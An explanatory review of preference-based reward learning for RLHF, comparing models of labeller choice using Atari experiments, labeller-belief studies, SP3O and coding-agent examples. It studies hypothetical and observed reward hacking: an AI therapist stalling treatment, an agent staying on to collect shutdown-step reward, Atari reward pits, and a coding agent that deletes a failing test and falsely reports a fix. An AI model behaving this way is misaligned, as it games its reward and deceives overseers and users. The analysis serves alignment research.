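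The example also suggests that the accuracy reached in the grid simulation may not be enough. The learned reward in the table, rescaled from 0 to 1 in the same way, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.04, less than half the error that remained after 15,000 choices on the grid. Random errors wouldn't necessarily favour the intermediate state, but a learner with the right model of choice could still produce a badly behaved agent if it had too little data. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

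Shaping avoids the trap because it rewards the change in value. Under the r̂ derived earlier, staying at the intermediate state would give a reward of −1 + V − V = −1, while in the three-state example the agent receives the learned reward again for every step it stays there.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in environments with two properties. High-reward states exist, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states, which the agent can visit often, have a high value but a reward well below average. Besides an Atari agent that stops at the top of a ladder, they give two hypothetical examples.

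One case is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on choices between therapy transcripts. Therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. The learned reward function would probably assign reward to the short periods of resistance, because they are steps towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the reward stops. The AI therapist could get more reward by repeatedly asking for short periods and never moving on to longer ones.

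The other is an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutting down, the agent may stay on to keep collecting that reward. Discussions of shutdown usually concern agents that stay on as a means to some other goal, whereas this one would get its reward directly by staying on.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also doubt that rewards learned in practice will exactly fit their definition, which requires the same β in every state. Their proof that a standard learner ends up with V applies only to clips of a single move. They say that with longer clips the learner would recover a mixture of reward and value, and that severe misalignment would still follow, but they don't prove this.

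In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat a reward function fitted to choices between clips as one example of a fixed objective that scores an agent by outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, making any such objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. This suggests that a better model of choice would not be enough without limits on the agent's capabilities or continued learning from people.

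## Trained agents and human labellers: how far the model fits practice

Marklund and colleagues use agents trained on two Atari games to illustrate the danger of treating means as ends. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues think the ladder agent's learned reward function gave it reward for being somewhere that usually leads to points.

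Van Roy's lecture notes credit the ladder agent to Christiano and colleagues, but their 2017 study didn't include Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added the game in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and the details of their experiment affect what we can conclude from the ladder example.

### Why the agent stayed on the ladder

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games, for 50 million steps each. A neural network learned the reward from up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips, on the assumption that choices follow the partial return. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. Lasting exploits appeared only when the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the frozen model's predicted reward rose while the game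 score collapsed.

The frozen models probably never learned from people. In most of the experiments, a program instead of a person chose between clips, according to the game score. Ibarz and colleagues froze the model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per set-up with human labellers. The program counted points and did not predict what would happen after a clip, so the models probably did not learn to rate the agent on the ladder highly from labellers who expected it to get the key next.

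Their own explanation is that the training data show that a clip contained points but not when the agent earned them. If clips that show the agent taking the key also tend to show it on the ladder just before, the network may attribute some of the points to the ladder. Another possible source is a set of automatic labels, used in some runs, that ranked every clip of the expert above a clip of the agent's early play. Those labels would favour climbing the ladder even in a clip with no points. So the ladder agent shows what can happen when a reward function rewards progress, but it's weak evidence that this reward came from human expectations.

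The runs with human labellers are better evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but the contractors seem to have looked further ahead anyway. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In games that require exploration, the contractors preferred clips where the agent seemed to be heading in a particular direction. This was meant to help, but it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

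Montezuma's Revenge is harder to interpret. The labeller penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Perhaps the labeller saw death as a setback on the way to the key, or perhaps they disliked watching the character die, in which case the penalty belongs in r. Careless mistakes also contributed. The human labellers chose wrongly in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, and simulated errors at that rate seriously harmed performance in this game but had little effect in most others.

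Ibarz and colleagues recommend that people keep labelling while the agent trains, so that they see any new exploit in the clips and can mark it down. That works if the labeller counts points, because standing on a ladder scores none, but it may not work if the labeller chooses by the bootstrapped return. A clip that ends at the top of the ladder ends nearer the key than most other clips do, so the labeller will keep preferring it, and a learner that assumes the partial return will keep rewarding the agent for standing there. The contractors kept labelling throughout training, and their agents still fell into reward pits.

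### What people's choices respond to

Knox and colleagues compared the scores against human choices in 2022 and found that regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. Using regret also produced learned reward functions closer to what people wanted. This is the main human evidence against the partial return, but it doesn't favour regret over the bootstrapped return. As *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out, every action in those tests had one certain outcome. When outcomes are certain, regret and the bootstrapped return predict the same choice between clips that start in the same state, provided V is the value of optimal behaviour.

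Because of luck, the quality of a decision can differ from the quality of its outcome, as with the winning lottery ticket. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* gives a similar example, in which a vehicle enters a tunnel and comes out of another one at random, losing 50 points at one of the exits. People's actual choices between clips like these would show whether they judge the outcome or the decision. The bootstrapped return can handle false beliefs only if people judge the outcome.

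Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether labellers' beliefs about an agent's competence influence their choices. For example, a labeller may prefer to see a self-driving car drive quickly past a hazard if they think it is skilful, but prefer it to slow down if they think it is clumsy.

In the experiment, 259 people were randomly assigned to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

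After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each. Dandekar and colleagues averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes will have the stronger preference for caution about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

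The partial return can't easily explain this result, because everyone saw the same clips and only the earlier video differed. The crashes may instead have made people dislike risk more, which would be a change in their goals. To check that the videos had affected beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. People who had seen the crashes wrote less favourably about the car's abilities. This supports an effect on beliefs but doesn't rule out an effect on goals as well.

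Dandekar and colleagues explain the choices with a version of the cumulative advantage in which the labeller imagines the agent's future behaviour, which needn't be optimal. If every action has one certain outcome, this score too differs from the bootstrapped return only by the value of the starting state. Their experiment is therefore compatible with Marklund and Van Roy's model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

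### Changing the labeller instead of the model

Marklund and Van Roy leave labellers' beliefs as they are and let V reflect them. Dandekar and colleagues would rather correct the beliefs. They tested how much harm false beliefs do in a simulated grid with cliffs. The agent acted at random a fixed share of the time, and the simulated labeller assumed either the correct share or a wrong one. The table shows the average return after training.

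| Labeller's assumed randomness | Agent never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the best result came when the labeller had accurate beliefs about the agent. The exception was the agent that acted at random 10 per cent of the time, which did better when the labeller thought it was perfect. The largest loss came when the labeller underestimated a perfect agent. Accurate beliefs helped less with the clumsier agents.

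The agent in this experiment learned its policy directly from the choices, without a separate reward function, so the labeller's misjudgement directly shaped its behaviour. Under Marklund and Van Roy's approach, the misjudgement would in principle be captured in V. The agent would then train on r and learn how far from the cliff to stay by falling off it a few times.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations and periodically showing them samples of its current behaviour. They warn that the samples must be representative, because a selection that hid the agent's failures would influence people's choices just as effectively. This remedy corrects only beliefs that the developers know are false. Developers who share a labeller's mistake about medicine or chess cannot correct it, and V would be most useful in that situation.

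*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes to train people to choose in the way the learner assumes. It reports three kinds of experiment:

- Showing people the calculated regret or partial return of each clip brought their choices close to whichever score the researchers wanted. This requires knowing the reward function already, so it serves only as a proof of concept.
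- Teaching people to follow one of the two scores also worked well in the task they had trained on. In a new task, the training failed for one of the scores, possibly because applying it there was too tiring.
- Changing only the wording of the question moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some combinations of score and setting.

These results suggest that no single score describes how people choose, since their choices depend on both their training and the question. They also raise the issue of which score to teach. A labeller who has learned to use regret still needs to know the best action, so false beliefs do as much harm as before. Partial return avoids that problem, but the labeller must ignore where a clip is heading, which the Atari contractors apparently found hard when simply told to do it. The experiments didn't test the bootstrapped return,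 which the paper leaves to future work. It might be the easiest to teach, because it lets people use their expectations without requiring those expectations to be right.

Developers can also show people how things turn out. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare whole trajectories that begin and end in the same state, so that expectations about the future cancel. However, a comparison of whole trajectories doesn't identify which steps made one better, and a trajectory in their simulation of insulin treatment has 5,760 steps. They accept this disadvantage and attribute some of the noise in their results to it. They simulated all the choices, and decided against using regret to generate them because calculating it in such environments required too much computation.

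### Longer clips or better guesses

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) use a score much like the bootstrapped return, except that the evaluator estimates the value of the final state-action pair if the agent keeps behaving as it has. They argue that this requires less of people than regret does, because an evaluator can watch the agent and extrapolate without knowing the best possible behaviour.

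But SP3O doesn't learn r or V. It uses the share of evaluators who prefer each clip to estimate the difference between the two scores, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Errors in the evaluators' estimates therefore affect the policy, and the only protection is to make the clips longer. Suppose that evaluators misjudge the final value by at most ν, that each clip has L steps, and that they watch N steps in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the policy is, measured on clips of that length, is no more than

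(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ · ν

With γ = 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 steps to 50 reduces the weight on the evaluators' error from 0.96 to 0.61. It also makes the other term about three times as large, because the same viewing time covers only a tenth as many clips. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with viewing time, as the formula predicts.

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against other methods that don't use a reward model. In the longest tasks, it did best on all three with at least one choice of clip length. However, the simulated evaluators had almost perfect foresight, because the program took the value of each clip's final state from what actually happened next. They also answered every comparison 50 times. For a task of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, this meant 900 pairs per update and 4.5 million answers over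 100 updates. The results support using short clips with a value at the end, but the experiments didn't test evaluators who are wrong about the future.

### Language models

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes most RLHF for language models as single-step. A labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, where the prompt is the starting state and each answer is a single action that ends the task. There is no later reward for V to estimate, and the best possible answer is the same for both, so all three scores predict the same choice.

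Labellers may still think about consequences. Someone comparing two pieces of medical advice will probably imagine what a patient would do with them. But if every comparison is between two single answers to one prompt, a learner cannot distinguish the labeller's expectations about consequences from a liking for the answer itself.

The scores diverge again when a model takes many steps to complete a task. For example, a user wants a coding agent to fix a bug. A working fix earns 10 points and each action loses a point. In clip A, the agent reads a file and writes a test that reproduces the bug. In clip B, it reads two files. The user expects the fix to take three more actions after clip A and six more after clip B, so the final states are worth 7 and 4. Subtracting a point for each of the two actions in each clip gives bootstrapped returns of 5 and 2, so she chooses A with probability 0.95.

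Both clips have a partial return of −2. A learner that assumes the partial return can match the user's choices only by adding 3 points to something in clip A, most likely to writing the test. If it adds the same amount for every test, each test yields a net 2 points, and six tests yield more than the fix. The agent then maximizes its reward by writing tests for as long as it can. A learner whose model includes a V can attribute the 3 points to the user's expectations instead, if it also sees clips of different lengths and clips that continue until the program works or fails.

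To apply this to real agents, developers would first have to decide what counts as a state. It might be the conversation so far, the contents of the files, or both, and the user may be thinking of something else, such as whether the agent has understood her. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that can't observe the state and has to infer it. They give the user's beliefs and goals as examples of what a language model can't see. Their bound on the error in the learned reward shrinks as people make more comparisons, except for the part that comes from the learner's imperfect model of the hidden state. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people compare total rewards, so their result doesn't cover choices that depend on expectations.

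The labeller may also see less than the learner does. Suppose the agent deletes the failing test and reports that it has fixed the bug, and the user reads only the report. She counts the 10 points as already earned. V can account for her mistakes about what will happen after the clip, but not about what happened during it, so the learner may credit the 10 points to deleting the test. To prevent this, Marklund and Van Roy's model would have to be combined with something like Lang and Forré's model of what people believe an AI has done.

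Comparing long trajectories also takes a lot of time. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person can compare 750 pairs of Atari clips in an hour, so 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. If comparing two coding sessions took ten minutes, the same number would take more than 1,100 hours. Van Roy suggests letting an AI choose between two long trajectories and give a short reason, so a person only has to agree or disagree. Alternatively, two AIs could debate which trajectory is better, with a person as judge. Either would save time, but the labeller would depend on an AI's account of what happened, and any error in that account could enter r in the same way as the deleted test.
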